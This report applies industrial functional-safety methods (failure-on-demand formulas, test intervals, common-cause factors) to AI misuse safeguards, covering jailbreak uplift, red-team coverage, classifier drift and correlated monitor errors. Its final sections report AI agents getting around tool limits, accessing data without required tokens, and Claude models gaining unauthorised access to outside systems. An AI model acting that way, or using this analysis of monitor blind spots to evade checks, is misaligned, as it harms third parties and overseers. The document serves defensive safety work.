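In an invented example, fifty novices a year make an attempt. With an unprotected model, one in ten of those who work for 60 days succeeds, and anyone who stops earlier fails. Without any model, the group would average 0.05 successes a year. The threshold is an uplift of 0.1 successes a year.

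| Situation | Days needed | Novices who persist that long | Successes a year | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguards | 60 | 20% | 1.0 | 0.95 |
| Each answer takes extra work, 120 days in all | 180 | 2% | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| One jailbreak, found in 30 days, works for every answer | 90 | 12% | 0.6 | 0.55 |
| Someone posts that jailbreak online | 60 | 20% | 1.0 | 0.95 |

Only the second situation meets the threshold. A universal jailbreak is so damaging because an attacker has to find it only once, and after it spreads, other attackers can use it without finding it themselves.

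A jailbreak that works only some of the time is much less useful to a novice who needs every step of a long process. Sharma and colleagues assumed a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer for each step, based on their most successful participant. The chance of getting detailed answers for all ten steps of a ten-step process would then be 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. This assumes that the steps are independent and equally difficult, and that the attacker can't fill the gaps in some other way.

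Clymer and colleagues call their uplift calculation a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. In the invented example, if 4% of novices rather than 2% persisted for 180 days, the uplift would be 0.15 and the protected model would fail. The red-teamers can measure the 120 days of extra work, but no test can show how many would-be attackers have the patience for it.

### One month to respond

An estimate made before release can go out of date quickly, because many more people then start looking for weaknesses. The developer in the example follows three policies:

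1. Before release, it estimates the risk and does not release a model that exceeds the threshold.
2. After release, red-teamers keep attacking the safeguards, and search social media and black markets for jailbreaks as real attackers would.
3. When the estimate shows that the risk is going to exceed the threshold, the developer improves the safeguards or restricts access within one month.

Clymer and colleagues describe the month as arbitrary. They checked whether it could be short enough by simulating a service in which a universal jailbreak suddenly defeated the safeguards. The risk rose quickly, but with the example settings it still took three months to cross the threshold. The vessel's shutdown function also has some margin of time.

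The developer also has to notice the jailbreak. If the correction takes one month and the risk crosses the threshold after three, the developer has two months to discover the jailbreak, which may not be enough if the attackers keep it secret. The argument does not work for harm that takes only a few requests or a few days, and Clymer and colleagues leave that problem open.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a correction that took less than a month. Fable 5 launched on 9 June. Researchers at Amazon found a technique that bypassed its safeguards and used it to get the model to identify software flaws and, in one case, to demonstrate how to exploit one. The US government learned of this and, on 12 June, imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. It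 then trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, and restored access on 1 July.

So a developer can fix a known weakness within a month, although the fix made the classifier block more harmless coding requests. The case is weaker evidence for the third policy as a whole. A government order, rather than an estimate of risk, led to the suspension, and less capable models could find the same flaws. The 99% figure also applies only to one technique that Anthropic already knew about.

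### Whether red-teamers outperform real novices

The safety case depends on the claim that individual red-teamers are, on average, more competent than individual novices, and have similar resources and good incentives. To support this claim, the developer hires people with a record of defeating safeguards, pays them well for success and does not give them shares in the company. The red-teamers can attempt the requests in any order and learn how well each answer scores, whereas a novice has to follow the order of the project and may not recognise a wrong answer.

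For a single red-teamer and a single novice, the claim is plausible. However, a public service faces a crowd of attackers. Suppose 50 red-teamers each have a 1% chance of finding a universal jailbreak in a month, and 100,000 members of the public each have a chance 100 times smaller. If they all work independently, the chances that at least one person finds it are

red-teamers: 1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 39%

public: 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99.995%

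The red team will probably miss the jailbreak, but the public will almost certainly find it. The person who finds it may have no interest in weapons and may post it only to show off. Clymer and colleagues recognise that the public may share jailbreaks, so red-teamers in the second policy search for published ones. But this search can only reveal a jailbreak after somebody has found it.

Red teams also differ in what they find. In Anthropic's tests, nobody in the reward programme found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage system, but experts working outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools. A developer who had only the programme's results would have overestimated the effort a skilled attacker needs. Sharma and colleagues, who paid participants once the answers they obtained were at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's, suggest that better incentives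 might have produced stronger attacks.

Attackers who use the most capable models may not be novices. Anthropic thinks Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. The example safety case starts from the claim that the model adds risk above the threshold only by helping novices, and a developer would need further evidence to make that claim about such a model. A state laboratory can hire people as skilled as the red team and employ them for longer. Its scientists can also correct mistakes in a partial answer that would stop a novice.

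### How much effort jailbreaks take

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, has the clearest official figures on the effort needed to jailbreak a model. The institute had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. For one leading model, an expert needed ten minutes to find and apply a publicly known method for obtaining answers about biological misuse. For another, released six months later, experts needed more than seven hours and had to develop a new method. The institute expects a novice would take far longer, but gives no measured time for novices.

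Protection varies with the type of misuse. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk from the same month, Davies (2025) of the UK AI Security Institute compared five hours to jailbreak a model for biological misuse with ten minutes for other harmful content. More capable models are not generally harder to jailbreak. The institute found that differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attack. The amount of work the developer had put into the safeguards mattered more.

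In spring 2026, the institute took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that it worked on all the malicious cyber queries OpenAI supplied, including in long sessions where the model worked as an agent. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but the institute could not verify the final version. Anthropic wrote on 30 June that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5, and that making any model fully resistant is probably impossible.

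Developers more often publish results from a fixed set of attacks. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of the requests in OpenAI's own cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a large improvement, but an attacker who finds a method behind the other 8.5% can keep using it. The percentage doesn't measure how long it would take to find one.

Measuring protection in hours of expert work comes closer to what the uplift calculation needs, but the number of hours can change even when the safeguards stay the same. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If attackers had such a tool, a figure based on manual work would overstate the effort they needed.

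Attackers can also buy expertise. At an illustrative rate of $200 an hour, seven hours of expert work would cost $1,400, well within the $30,000 budget of the novice in the safety case. The developer in that example therefore pays for reported jailbreaks, and buys them on black markets when the price falls to a level a novice might pay. The price of a working jailbreak could be a useful measure alongside hours, because it should fall when new tools or shared methods make jailbreaks easier to produce, but it can't account for jailbreaks that attackers keep for themselves.

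## Proof-test intervals for a safeguard that does not wear out

If experts need seven hours to jailbreak a model, that figure holds only for the day they tried. A month later, somebody may have published a method that takes ten minutes. Shutdown valves in industrial plants present a similar problem because they can seize at any time between tests. Engineers use a formula to calculate the average protection a valve gives for a chosen test interval. A developer can use the same formula for a classifier, within limits, although a classifier has no parts that seize.

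### The formula for one valve

Suppose hidden dangerous faults arise in a valve at a constant rate λ, and technicians test it every T hours. Just after a test, the valve works. After another t hours, the probability that it has a hidden fault is about λt, as long as this number is small. The probability rises in a straight line until the next test and then drops back to zero, so its graph looks like the teeth of a saw. The 61508 Association's *Reliability* (2024) averages it over one interval:

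average PFD = (1/T) × ∫₀ᵀ λt dt = λT/2

The valve also gives no protection while it waits for repair. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *PFD formulas in IEC 61508*, therefore multiply the fault rate by the whole average downtime, which is half the test interval plus the repair time R:

average PFD = λ × (T/2 + R) = λT/2 + λR

The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations* (2024) has data for a shutdown valve with its actuator and solenoid. Hidden dangerous faults arise at a rate of 2.1 per million hours, or about one in 54 years. With a test every year and 120 hours for a repair,

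0.0000021 × (4,380 + 120) = 0.0095

This is just inside the SIL 2 band. A single pressure sensor with the association's figures adds about 0.002, which puts the whole function in SIL 1. Testing both devices twice a year lowers the total to 0.006, which is back in SIL 2.

The formula assumes a perfect test. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Imperfect Proof-Testing*, explain what that means: the test conditions match those of a real demand, the test reveals every hidden fault and causes none, and the repair leaves the valve as good as new. In the association's example, technicians time the valve as it closes and inspect it, but do not check it for internal leaks, so they find only 85% of dangerous faults. The other 15% stay until somebody overhauls the valve. If that happens every ten years,

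0.85 × 0.0095 + 0.15 × 0.0000021 × (43,800 + 120) = 0.008 + 0.014 = 0.022

The few faults that the test misses now contribute more to the PFD than all the faults it finds.

Some plants use an imperfect test on purpose. Closing a shutdown valve fully usually stops production, so a partial-stroke test moves the valve only 10–20% of the way. This shows whether the valve has stuck, but not whether it would close completely or leak. Suppose a plant that does a yearly full test adds a monthly partial test, which finds 60% of the hidden faults and leaves the rest for the full test. Ignoring repair time, the PFD falls from 0.0092 to 0.0041. The plant can keep that improvement or do the full test less often to save money.

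### A test that should always give the same result

Software has no physical parts to wear out. Holloway (2015), in *Fault, Failure and Reliability Again (short)*, writes that software does not handle a sequence of inputs correctly one day and then fail on the same sequence in the same environment the next. He adds that this may hold strictly only for deterministic programs. *Qualitative Considerations on PFDavg and Bernoulli-pfd* likewise models a software component with a constant probability of failure over its service life, and treats the average PFD as a measure designed mainly for hardware.

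If a classifier blocked 300 test requests in January and nobody has changed it, it should block the same 300 in December. Any mistake in its training was there from the first day. On this view, the failure rate λ is zero, so a developer learns nothing by repeating the test, and the test interval makes no difference.

The objection is correct about repeating the same test, but it depends on the surroundings staying the same. Even the vessel's shutdown function can stop protecting it without any wear. The function trips at 80 bar and may take 15 seconds to act, and the vessel bursts at 110 bar. If the plant installs a stronger feed pump and the pressure starts rising by 3 bar a second, the vessel can burst 10 seconds after the trip, before the shutdown acts, although every part of the function works as well as before.

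Plant engineers can review a safety function when they install a new pump. A developer can likewise review its classifier when it updates the model, which may then phrase dangerous answers in ways that the classifier's training didn't cover. But nobody tells the developer when an attacker invents a new jailbreak, and users can gradually move to languages or subjects that the training barely covered. To notice these changes, the developer has to keep testing with new requests.

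In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) measured this loss of protection. They collected 3,900 jailbreak attempts and 19,650 harmless requests from February to December 2023, trained a detector on the first month of data and left it unchanged. Its miss rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over nine months. The researchers assumed that attackers did not know about the detector, so the rise came from general changes in jailbreaks. Attackers who study one classifier could defeat it sooner. The speed of this rise is a poor guide to current services because the data are old and the researchers partly simulated the spread of jailbreaks, using votes on a website that listed them.

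More recently, *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reported that a guardrail from Sangfor, a Chinese technology company, faced 15 new threat scenarios in two months. These included familiar requests in disguise, such as ones rewritten in classical Chinese, and harmful subjects that the guardrail had never learned, such as help with gambling.

### Two test schedules for a classifier

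For a classifier, λ can stand for the rate at which new effective bypasses appear, T for the time between searches for them, and R for the time it takes to block one. The result is the share of time during which protection is compromised. With an invented rate of two bypasses a year:

| Schedule | Undiscovered bypasses | Bypasses awaiting repair | Protection compromised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly tests, one week to repair | 2 × 1/24 = 8.3% | 2 × 1/52 = 3.8% | 12% |
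| Weekly tests, one day to repair | 2 × 1/104 = 1.9% | 2 × 1/365 = 0.5% | 2.5% |

The monthly schedule does not meet SIL 1, which allows at most 10%. The weekly schedule falls within the SIL 1 band. To reach SIL 2, the developer would have to find and block the average bypass within 1.8 days of its first appearance.

Repair time accounts for nearly a third of the classifier's downtime under the monthly schedule, compared with less than 3% of the valve's. If a developer took the full month that the example misuse safety case allows for a correction, repairs alone would leave protection compromised 17% of the time.

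Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) gives an estimate of much the same quantity for the classifiers that protect against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic expected highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks to be available on at most one day in every five to ten. That upper limit is 10–20% of the time, so the estimate does not establish SIL 1 performance. It is a forecast rather than a measurement, and it leaves out jailbreaks that attackers keep to themselves. However, Anthropic expected most of these jailbreaks to make the model's answers worse, which the formula ignores.

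λ is the least certain number in the calculation. According to the 61508 Association, failure rates for similar components often vary by up to a factor of three either side of the norm. Nobody has comparable records for bypasses, and the rate depends on what counts as one. Sangfor's 15 scenarios in two months would be 90 a year. If each update took 20 hours and new threats arrived independently, at least one known gap would be awaiting repair 19% of the time. But a gap that covers only gambling is a much smaller failure than a universal jailbreak.

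### Missed bypasses, clustered attacks and risky repairs

Even a good search misses some bypasses. Suppose the weekly tests find 90% of them, and the other 10% last until the developer replaces the classifier at the end of the year. The bypasses that the tests find compromise protection 2.2% of the time. The missed ones appear only once in five years, but each lasts half a year on average, which adds 10%. The total is about 12%, as bad as monthly tests that find every bypass.

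Engineers could calculate the 85% coverage of the valve test because they had records of how such valves fail. A developer knows how many bypasses its testers found, but not how many exist. It could roughly estimate the total by having two teams search separately. If one team finds ten bypasses, the other finds eight, and four of these are the same, the total is about 10 × 8 ÷ 4 = 20, of which the teams have found 14. The estimate will be too low if some bypasses are hard for both teams to find.

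Even extensive testing can miss a bypass. Anthropic reported testing Fable 5's safeguards for thousands of hours before launch, but a bypass Amazon's researchers found led to the model's suspension three days after launch.

*Partial Proof Testing Example*, from Britain's workplace safety regulator, HSE, restricts the λT/2 formula to low-demand functions, and a public AI service's classifier is not one. The 2.5% can still describe the share of time during which protection is compromised, but unless attackers arrive at the same rate whether or not a bypass exists, it does not equal the share of demands that get through.

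A bypass attracts attackers, whereas a seized shutdown valve does not make an overpressure more likely. Suppose a service normally faces 20 campaigns a year, but they arrive ten times as often while a bypass is circulating. During the 2.5% of the year when protection is compromised, about five campaigns arrive and succeed. About 19.5 arrive during the rest of the year and fail. The probability that a campaign succeeds is therefore about 20%, eight times the share of time that protection is compromised.

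Technicians can replace a broken valve with one of the same design, but a developer who retrains a classifier to block a bypass has made a new classifier. Anthropic tested this kind of retraining on about 16,000 prompts from earlier red-teaming. It had a language model write variations on the jailbreaks in the older half of the prompts, then trained the classifier on those variations. Attacks in the newer half succeeded 0.53% of the time instead of 11%. However, the classifier's false-alarm rate on some harmless material, including advanced biology questions, rose from 17.9% to 21.5%.

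The developer therefore has to check that the new version still blocks the old attacks and still allows ordinary requests. Anthropic could train a classifier in 30–40 minutes and evaluate it in one to two hours, although deploying it sometimes took days. With weekly tests, if more thorough checks lengthened the repair from one day to eight, protection would be compromised 6.3% of the time instead of 2.5%. A developer who skips the checks closes the known bypass sooner but may introduce another.

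One alternative is to take the equipment out of service during the repair, as a plant can stop production while a valve is being fixed. Anthropic's suspension of Fable 5 had this effect, preventing use of the bypass on the public service for 19 days along with every other use of the model.

Automatic retraining can shorten repairs, but it can also reinforce a detector's mistakes. Piet and colleagues retrained their detector every week on its own past verdicts, without new human labels. This reduced the miss rate from 4% to 0.3% at a rate of one false alarm per 1,000 harmless requests. It worked because most of the jailbreaks changed slowly. But if the detector mistakes an entirely new kind of attack for a harmless request, it is then trained on that mistake as a correct answer.

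Sangfor has people confirm each new threat and take over if the automatic system can't deal with it. For each confirmed threat, the system generates about 4,000 training examples, half of them harmless. Without harmless examples in classical Chinese, for instance, the guardrail might learn to block everything written in that style. The system handled 14 of the 15 new scenarios without a human takeover.

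### What developers test, and how often

Plant operators distinguish proof tests from diagnostic tests, which NTNU's lecture notes define as automatic partial tests using built-in self-checks. A developer can run a diagnostic test by sending known jailbreaks through the service every hour. This would quickly reveal a disconnected classifier, but it would not reveal new jailbreaks. Finding those requires a search, which is closer to a proof test.

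Bug bounties pay outsiders to search for flaws. Anthropic's 2025 safeguards report describes a programme that offered $1,500 to $26,000 for universal jailbreaks, depending on their quality and how widely they worked. Anthropic calculated that a skilled tester who needed 50 hours to find the best kind would earn $520 an hour. A bounty has no fixed test interval, because outsiders search when they think the reward is worth their time. According to Anthropic, an earlier round covered classifiers that it had not yet deployed publicly, so that round resembles the acceptance test of a new valve more than a periodic proof test. After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic opened a programme for reports of cybersecurity jailbreaks in the live model.

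Government institutes have tested safeguards on a schedule. *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI to strengthen AI safety*, a 2025 summary of an OpenAI announcement, describes weekly red-teaming by the UK AI Security Institute. The institute began attacking the safeguards against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 in May 2025, and CyberScoop reports that this work ran until August.

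The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found security flaws in ChatGPT Agent that OpenAI's engineers had at first considered useless to an attacker. CAISI combined them with a known method of hijacking AI agents and could take over another user's agent about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. The better of the two invented schedules combines weekly tests with one-day repairs, but the real examples of each come from different safeguards, and neither safeguard has been shown to meet both.

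Automated attackers could shorten the interval further. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an automated red team, trained by reinforcement learning, that looks for ways to exploit the company's browser agent before real attackers use them.

The table sets the published times beside the terms of the formula.

| Practice | Stated time | Closest term in the formula |
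|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute's tests of OpenAI's biological safeguards | Weekly, May to August 2025 | Test interval |
| OpenAI's repair of the ChatGPT Agent flaws | One business day | Repair time |
| Sangfor's guardrail update for a new threat | 16–24 hours, down from 40–90 | Repair time |
| Anthropic's adjustments to existing classifiers | Often 1–10 days | Repair time |
| Anthropic's redesign after a fundamental weakness | Weeks to months | Repair time |
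| Anthropic's reassessment of its safeguards, under the 2025 report | At least once a year | None, as it reviews the whole safety argument |

Redesign time matters most for the worst bypasses. If two appeared each year and each took two months to repair, protection would be compromised about a third of the time, however often the developer tested. Anthropic's draft severity scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks accounts for slow repairs by letting reviewers raise a jailbreak's score when no near-term fix exists.

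Company safety policies also set intervals for evaluating models. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, found that nine of twelve policies specified when or how often to run evaluations, typically during training, before deployment and afterwards. These evaluations mainly measure what a model can do, so they test the equipment rather than its protection. They still help in deciding when to retest the protection, because a harmless gap in it can become dangerous as the model becomes more capable. The third version of Anthropic's policy also calls for risk reports every three to six months, which cover safeguards as well as capabilities.

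Some reviews happen when something changes, rather than on a schedule. Under the 2025 safeguards report, Anthropic had to review its safeguards before releasing a substantially different model, putting an existing model into a new kind of product, or offering new access such as fine-tuning. If it learned of a change that could seriously weaken its safety argument, it had to investigate and take corrective action within 30 days. A plant does a similar review after it installs a stronger pump.

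## Whether the guardrail fails independently of the model

A developer who can't find every bypass quickly can put a second safeguard behind the first. If each misses one hazardous request in ten and they fail independently, the two together miss one in 100. Plant engineers work hard to make safeguards independent. Independence is harder to achieve when both safeguards are language models, or when one is part of the model it guards.

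### Why engineers keep protection separate

The vessel's shutdown function has its own pressure sensor. Suppose the plant saved money by having it share the control loop's sensor instead, and that sensor stuck at a low reading once in 50 years. The control loop would respond by closing the outlet valve to raise the pressure. The real pressure would climb, but the shutdown function would receive the same low reading and do nothing. However reliable the logic unit and shutdown valve were, the vessel would burst once in 50 years from this cause alone, compared with a tolerable frequency of once in 10,000 years.

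Multiplying the demand rate by the probability of failure on demand (PFD) gives the wrong answer here, because one fault both creates the demand and disables the protection. Under IEC 61508, safety-related systems should preferably be separate from the equipment and its control system, according to *Controls and Machine Protection Systems* (Carrone, 2016), a paper from the SLAC accelerator laboratory. The standard allows a safety function inside the control system, under rules that stop failures of less critical functions from affecting more critical ones.

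Separate devices can still fail together if they have the same design, because a duplicate protects against a broken chip but not against a design error. Carrone gives the example of the first Ariane 5 rocket, which in 1996 carried two navigation units with identical hardware and software. Its designers had reused the software from Ariane 4, which had different requirements. During the first 39 seconds of the flight, the software in the active unit produced a number too large for it to handle, and the unit shut down. The main computer couldn't switch to the backup, which had shut down for the same reason in the previous 72-millisecond data cycle. The rocket veered off course and broke up.

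### The beta factor

Engineers allow for common cause failures with the beta factor, β, which is the share of a device's failures that would affect all the redundant devices at once. If two layers each fail with probability p, then

probability that both fail = βp + ((1 − β)p)²

The first term covers shared causes, and the second covers separate failures that happen to coincide. For two layers that each fail 10% of the time, with a fifth of the failures sharing a cause,

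0.2 × 0.1 + (0.8 × 0.1)² = 0.02 + 0.0064 = 0.0264

The layers fail together about 2.6% of the time instead of 1%. The table extends the calculation to other values of β and to a third layer that also fails 10% of the time.

| Share of failures with a common cause (β) | Two layers both fail | Three layers all fail |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 1.8% | 1.1% |
| 20% | 2.6% | 2.1% |
| 50% | 5.3% | 5.0% |

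If the layers fail fully independently, the third layer reduces failures by a factor of ten. With β at 20%, it reduces them by a factor of only 1.3, and adding more layers cannot bring the failure rate below 2%. A developer therefore gains more from finding out what the existing layers have in common than from adding another similar one.

### What a guardrail shares with the model

Suppose a model's training data contains almost nothing about the dangers of a certain toxic compound. The model may be able to work out how to make the compound from its knowledge of general chemistry, but it doesn't refuse because it hasn't learned that the compound is dangerous. A classifier trained on the same data may also fail to flag it.

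Classifiers often come from the same family as the model they guard. *Constitutional Classifiers++* describes classifiers for Claude Opus 4 that Anthropic fine-tuned from its smaller models Claude Haiku 3.5 and, later, Claude Haiku 4.5. Fine-tuning teaches the smaller model a new task, but most of its knowledge comes from its earlier training, which probably overlaps with that of Opus. Using a related model has an advantage, because a guardrail has to understand the languages, codes and subjects that the model can use. An unrelated classifier with less knowledge might share fewer blind spots with the model but still miss more harmful content.

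The cheap check of internal activity in Anthropic's final system is a linear probe. As a model processes text, the layers of its network produce long lists of numbers called activations. The probe multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and turns the total into an estimated probability of harm:

probability = σ(W · ψ + b)

Here ψ is the list of activations, W is the list of weights, b is a constant, and σ is a function that converts any number to one between 0 and 1. Anthropic trained the probe on averages over several consecutive word fragments so one odd fragment would not trigger it. The probe adds almost no computation because the model has already computed the activations.

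A probe classifies the model's activations, which places the safety function's sensor inside the equipment. Unlike a pressure sensor, which takes its own measurement of the gas, a probe can use only the information in activations that the model computes. It may therefore fail to recognize a toxic compound for the same reason that the model failed to refuse. Retraining the model changes the activations, so the developer has to test the probe again and perhaps refit it. If the developer used the probe's outputs to train the model, the model could learn to give the same harmful answers with activations that the probe doesn't flag.

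A permission rule, a speed limiter on a robot, and a test computer with no network connection have no training data to share with the model, so gaps in the model's knowledge don't affect them. They can still fail through bad configuration or faulty hardware, and they detect much less than a trained guardrail does.

| Guardrail | What it has in common with the model | What it can detect |
|---|---|---|
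| Classifier from the same family | Developer, training methods and probably much of the data | Harm in almost any subject the model can write about |
| Classifier from another company's family | Probably much of the same public text | The same, if the classifier is capable enough |
| Probe | The model's own computation | Harm reflected in the activations, including some that the text doesn't show |
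| Permission rule or hardware limit | Nothing learned, though it may run on the same servers | Only the commands or quantities it covers |

The TR 5469 text from the Bureau of Indian Standards allows a monitor that itself uses AI if the monitor is independent enough of the main system to justify the choice. To make redundant AI components less likely to fail together, it suggests using different teams, labelling rules, problem formulations, training data, hardware, sensors and types of AI. A Haiku classifier that guards Opus differs from it in the problem it solves and the labels used in its final training, but would differ little in training data and type of AI. The text also mentions monitors trained on the main model's outputs, which could learn that model's mistakes along with its correct answers.

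According to the same report, a developer who relies on redundancy in a safety argument should demonstrate through simulation that the networks have no common cause failures. For a classifier on a public service, simulations can cover known attacks but not attacks that people haven't invented yet. Bloomfield and Rushby have little doubt that diverse components make a system more reliable, but they add that the size of the benefit is very hard to quantify. Diversity therefore probably improves safety more than it improves confidence in that safety.

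### How often language models make the same mistakes

Researchers have measured how much the errors of different language models overlap, mostly on questions with known answers. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used two public collections of answers to multiple-choice questions to measure how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong.

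| Collection | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

Models agreed more often when they came from the same company or, in the Hugging Face data, had the same basic architecture. More accurate models also agreed more often, even when their developers and architectures differed. Two models, one from Google and one from the company Writer, chose the same wrong answer more than 99% of the time, though the companies have no publicly stated connection.

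These percentages can't serve as beta factors because Kim and colleagues started with questions that both models had already failed. The only error a classifier can make on a hazardous request is to allow it, so a beta factor has to reflect whether two safeguards fail on the same request.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure of similarity that allows for accuracy, because two good models agree often simply by being right:

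similarity = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A score of zero means that two models agree no more than independent models of the same accuracy would. Goel and colleagues then had nine models mark the written answers of 39 models without seeing the correct answers. The markers gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, even after an adjustment for accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct but only 67% of a Llama model's, although on a multiple-choice version of the test the Llama model scored 51% and the smaller Qwen model 41%. A monitor with this bias would let through more errors from the models it most resembles. They also found that models' mistakes became more alike as the models became more capable.

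Adding more monitors may help little. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families how the sentences in each of 1,000 pairs were related, and compared the answers with the majority view of 100 people. All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs. If their errors had been independent, this would have happened less than once. With an average correlation of 0.391 between the models' errors, the panel was worth

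9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2 independent votes

At that correlation, even an unlimited number of models would be equivalent to only about 2.6 independent models. Some sentence pairs are ambiguous, so a few of the shared errors may be reasonable readings. But Kohli found that differences in difficulty explained at most about 14% of the panel's shortfall in accuracy on this test.

### From correlation to joint misses

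A correlation can go directly into the calculation for two layers. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use the formula

probability that both miss = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

where p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates and ρ is the correlation between the errors. For two layers that each miss 10%, the earlier beta factor of 20% is equivalent to a correlation of 0.18.

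Gorbett and colleagues had 15 open-weight models from five families judge true and false statements, and recorded how often two models both accepted a false one. With one type of probe, the average correlation was 0.36 for models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families. In the example with 10% miss rates, these correlations would mean joint misses of 4.2% and 3.3%. Changing family made little difference in the experiment, where both models accepted 9.8% of the false statements in same-family pairs and 8.9% in cross-family pairs. With a second type of probe, the cross-family pairs did slightly worse. Joint acceptance rates for individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so Gorbett and colleagues regard a monitor's family as less important than its accuracy.

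That advice suits the fairly high error rates in their experiment. For layers that rarely fail, correlation matters much more. In the earlier example, users sent 10,000 dangerous requests a year, refusal training failed on 5% of them, and the classifier missed 1%. If the layers were independent, five dangerous answers a year would get through. With a correlation of 0.26,

0.05 × 0.01 + 0.26 × √(0.05 × 0.95) × √(0.01 × 0.99) ≈ 0.0061

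which is 61 dangerous answers a year. More than 90% of them come from the correlation term. The value of 0.26 comes from statements that were true or false, and the correlation between refusals and a classifier could be higher or lower.

The developer can avoid guessing by testing the classifier only on requests that have already got past the refusal training. In this example, the classifier would miss about 12% of those requests instead of 1%. The model refuses 95% of hazardous requests, so collecting 300 that get past it would take about 6,000.

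Gorbett and colleagues also describe a way to detect shared errors without knowing the correct answers. They give two models a pair of opposite statements, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72". If both models accept both statements, they must have made the same mistake. A developer could try this on two monitors by asking whether a command deletes customer records and, separately, whether it leaves them all in place. The check misses a shared error when both monitors accept only the false statement, because their answers are as consistent as correct ones. Depending on the method, the check found between 30% and 78% of the shared errors in the models' written answers, and between 5% and 77% of those in the probes.

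### Safeguards that catch different cases

Anthropic's results are more encouraging. In tests on stored jailbreaks, probes and external classifiers appeared to pick up partly different signals, and combining them worked better than using either alone. The final system therefore uses a probe and a classifier together to evaluate suspicious exchanges.

This is consistent with the evidence of correlated errors, because two safeguards can share many of their misses and still catch more attacks together than either does alone. Suppose a probe and a classifier each miss 10% of attacks, and both miss the same 5%. Their errors have a correlation of 0.44, yet using both halves the number of misses. The pair's risk reduction factor is 20, and it would be a mistake to claim the factor of 100 that independent errors would give. Gorbett and colleagues also found that pairs of probes accepted 9.1% of false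 statements, compared with 13.3% for pairs of the models' written answers. The improvement came from greater accuracy, since the probes' errors were at least as correlated. However, they compared probes on different models, whereas Anthropic combined a probe with an external classifier.

One kind of dependence helps the guardrail, because a disguise that makes a classifier fail can also make the model perform worse. Anthropic tested two attacks of a kind that had evaded its older classifiers. One cut Claude Opus 4's score on a difficult science test from 74.2% to 32.3%, and the other cut it to 49%. Because the loss varied so much, Anthropic expects that attackers could find disguises that reduce the model's performance less.

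Anthropic also runs production monitors built on interpretability tools, which translate a model's internal activity into text. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. A developer can treat such a monitor as process engineers treat ordinary control, crediting it with a modest reduction in risk and relying on other safeguards for the main reduction.

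### Equipment that can work around its protection

A power press can't move its own light curtain, but its operator can, and people sometimes bypass a guard to finish a job faster. An AI agent is the equipment under control, but it could also bypass a guardrail as an operator might, because it chooses its own actions and may have access to the systems that restrict it.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases from its own testing and work, including Claude getting around limits on a tool and accessing data without the required token or payment. Some cases involved websites of US government agencies. Anthropic found minimal real-world impact, but the cases matter for functional safety because the model, which is the equipment under control, defeated a restriction. A probability of failure on demand (PFD) based on random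 faults in the restriction would leave these cases out.

This can happen even if the agent has no wish to deceive. Suppose it can finish a task in ten ways, all forbidden, and a guardrail blocks nine. If the agent picks one way at random and then stops, the guardrail's miss rate is 10%. If the agent keeps trying after each block, it will always reach the one that isn't blocked. Ending the task at the first block brings the miss rate back to 10%.

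*Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a safety function that Anthropic has built for its test environments. A classifier looks for aggressive attempts to probe or escape the environment and for unexpected internet access. When it flags either, the system blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

Several safeguards can also depend on the same assumption about their environment. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet. The same mistake removed the network barrier and made the instructions false, so Claude was less likely to apply any caution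 it would have shown towards a real target. The models were also running without their usual cybersecurity safeguards, as is standard in such tests. One partner built all four evaluations, so the incidents are better evidence of one common cause than of four separate failures.

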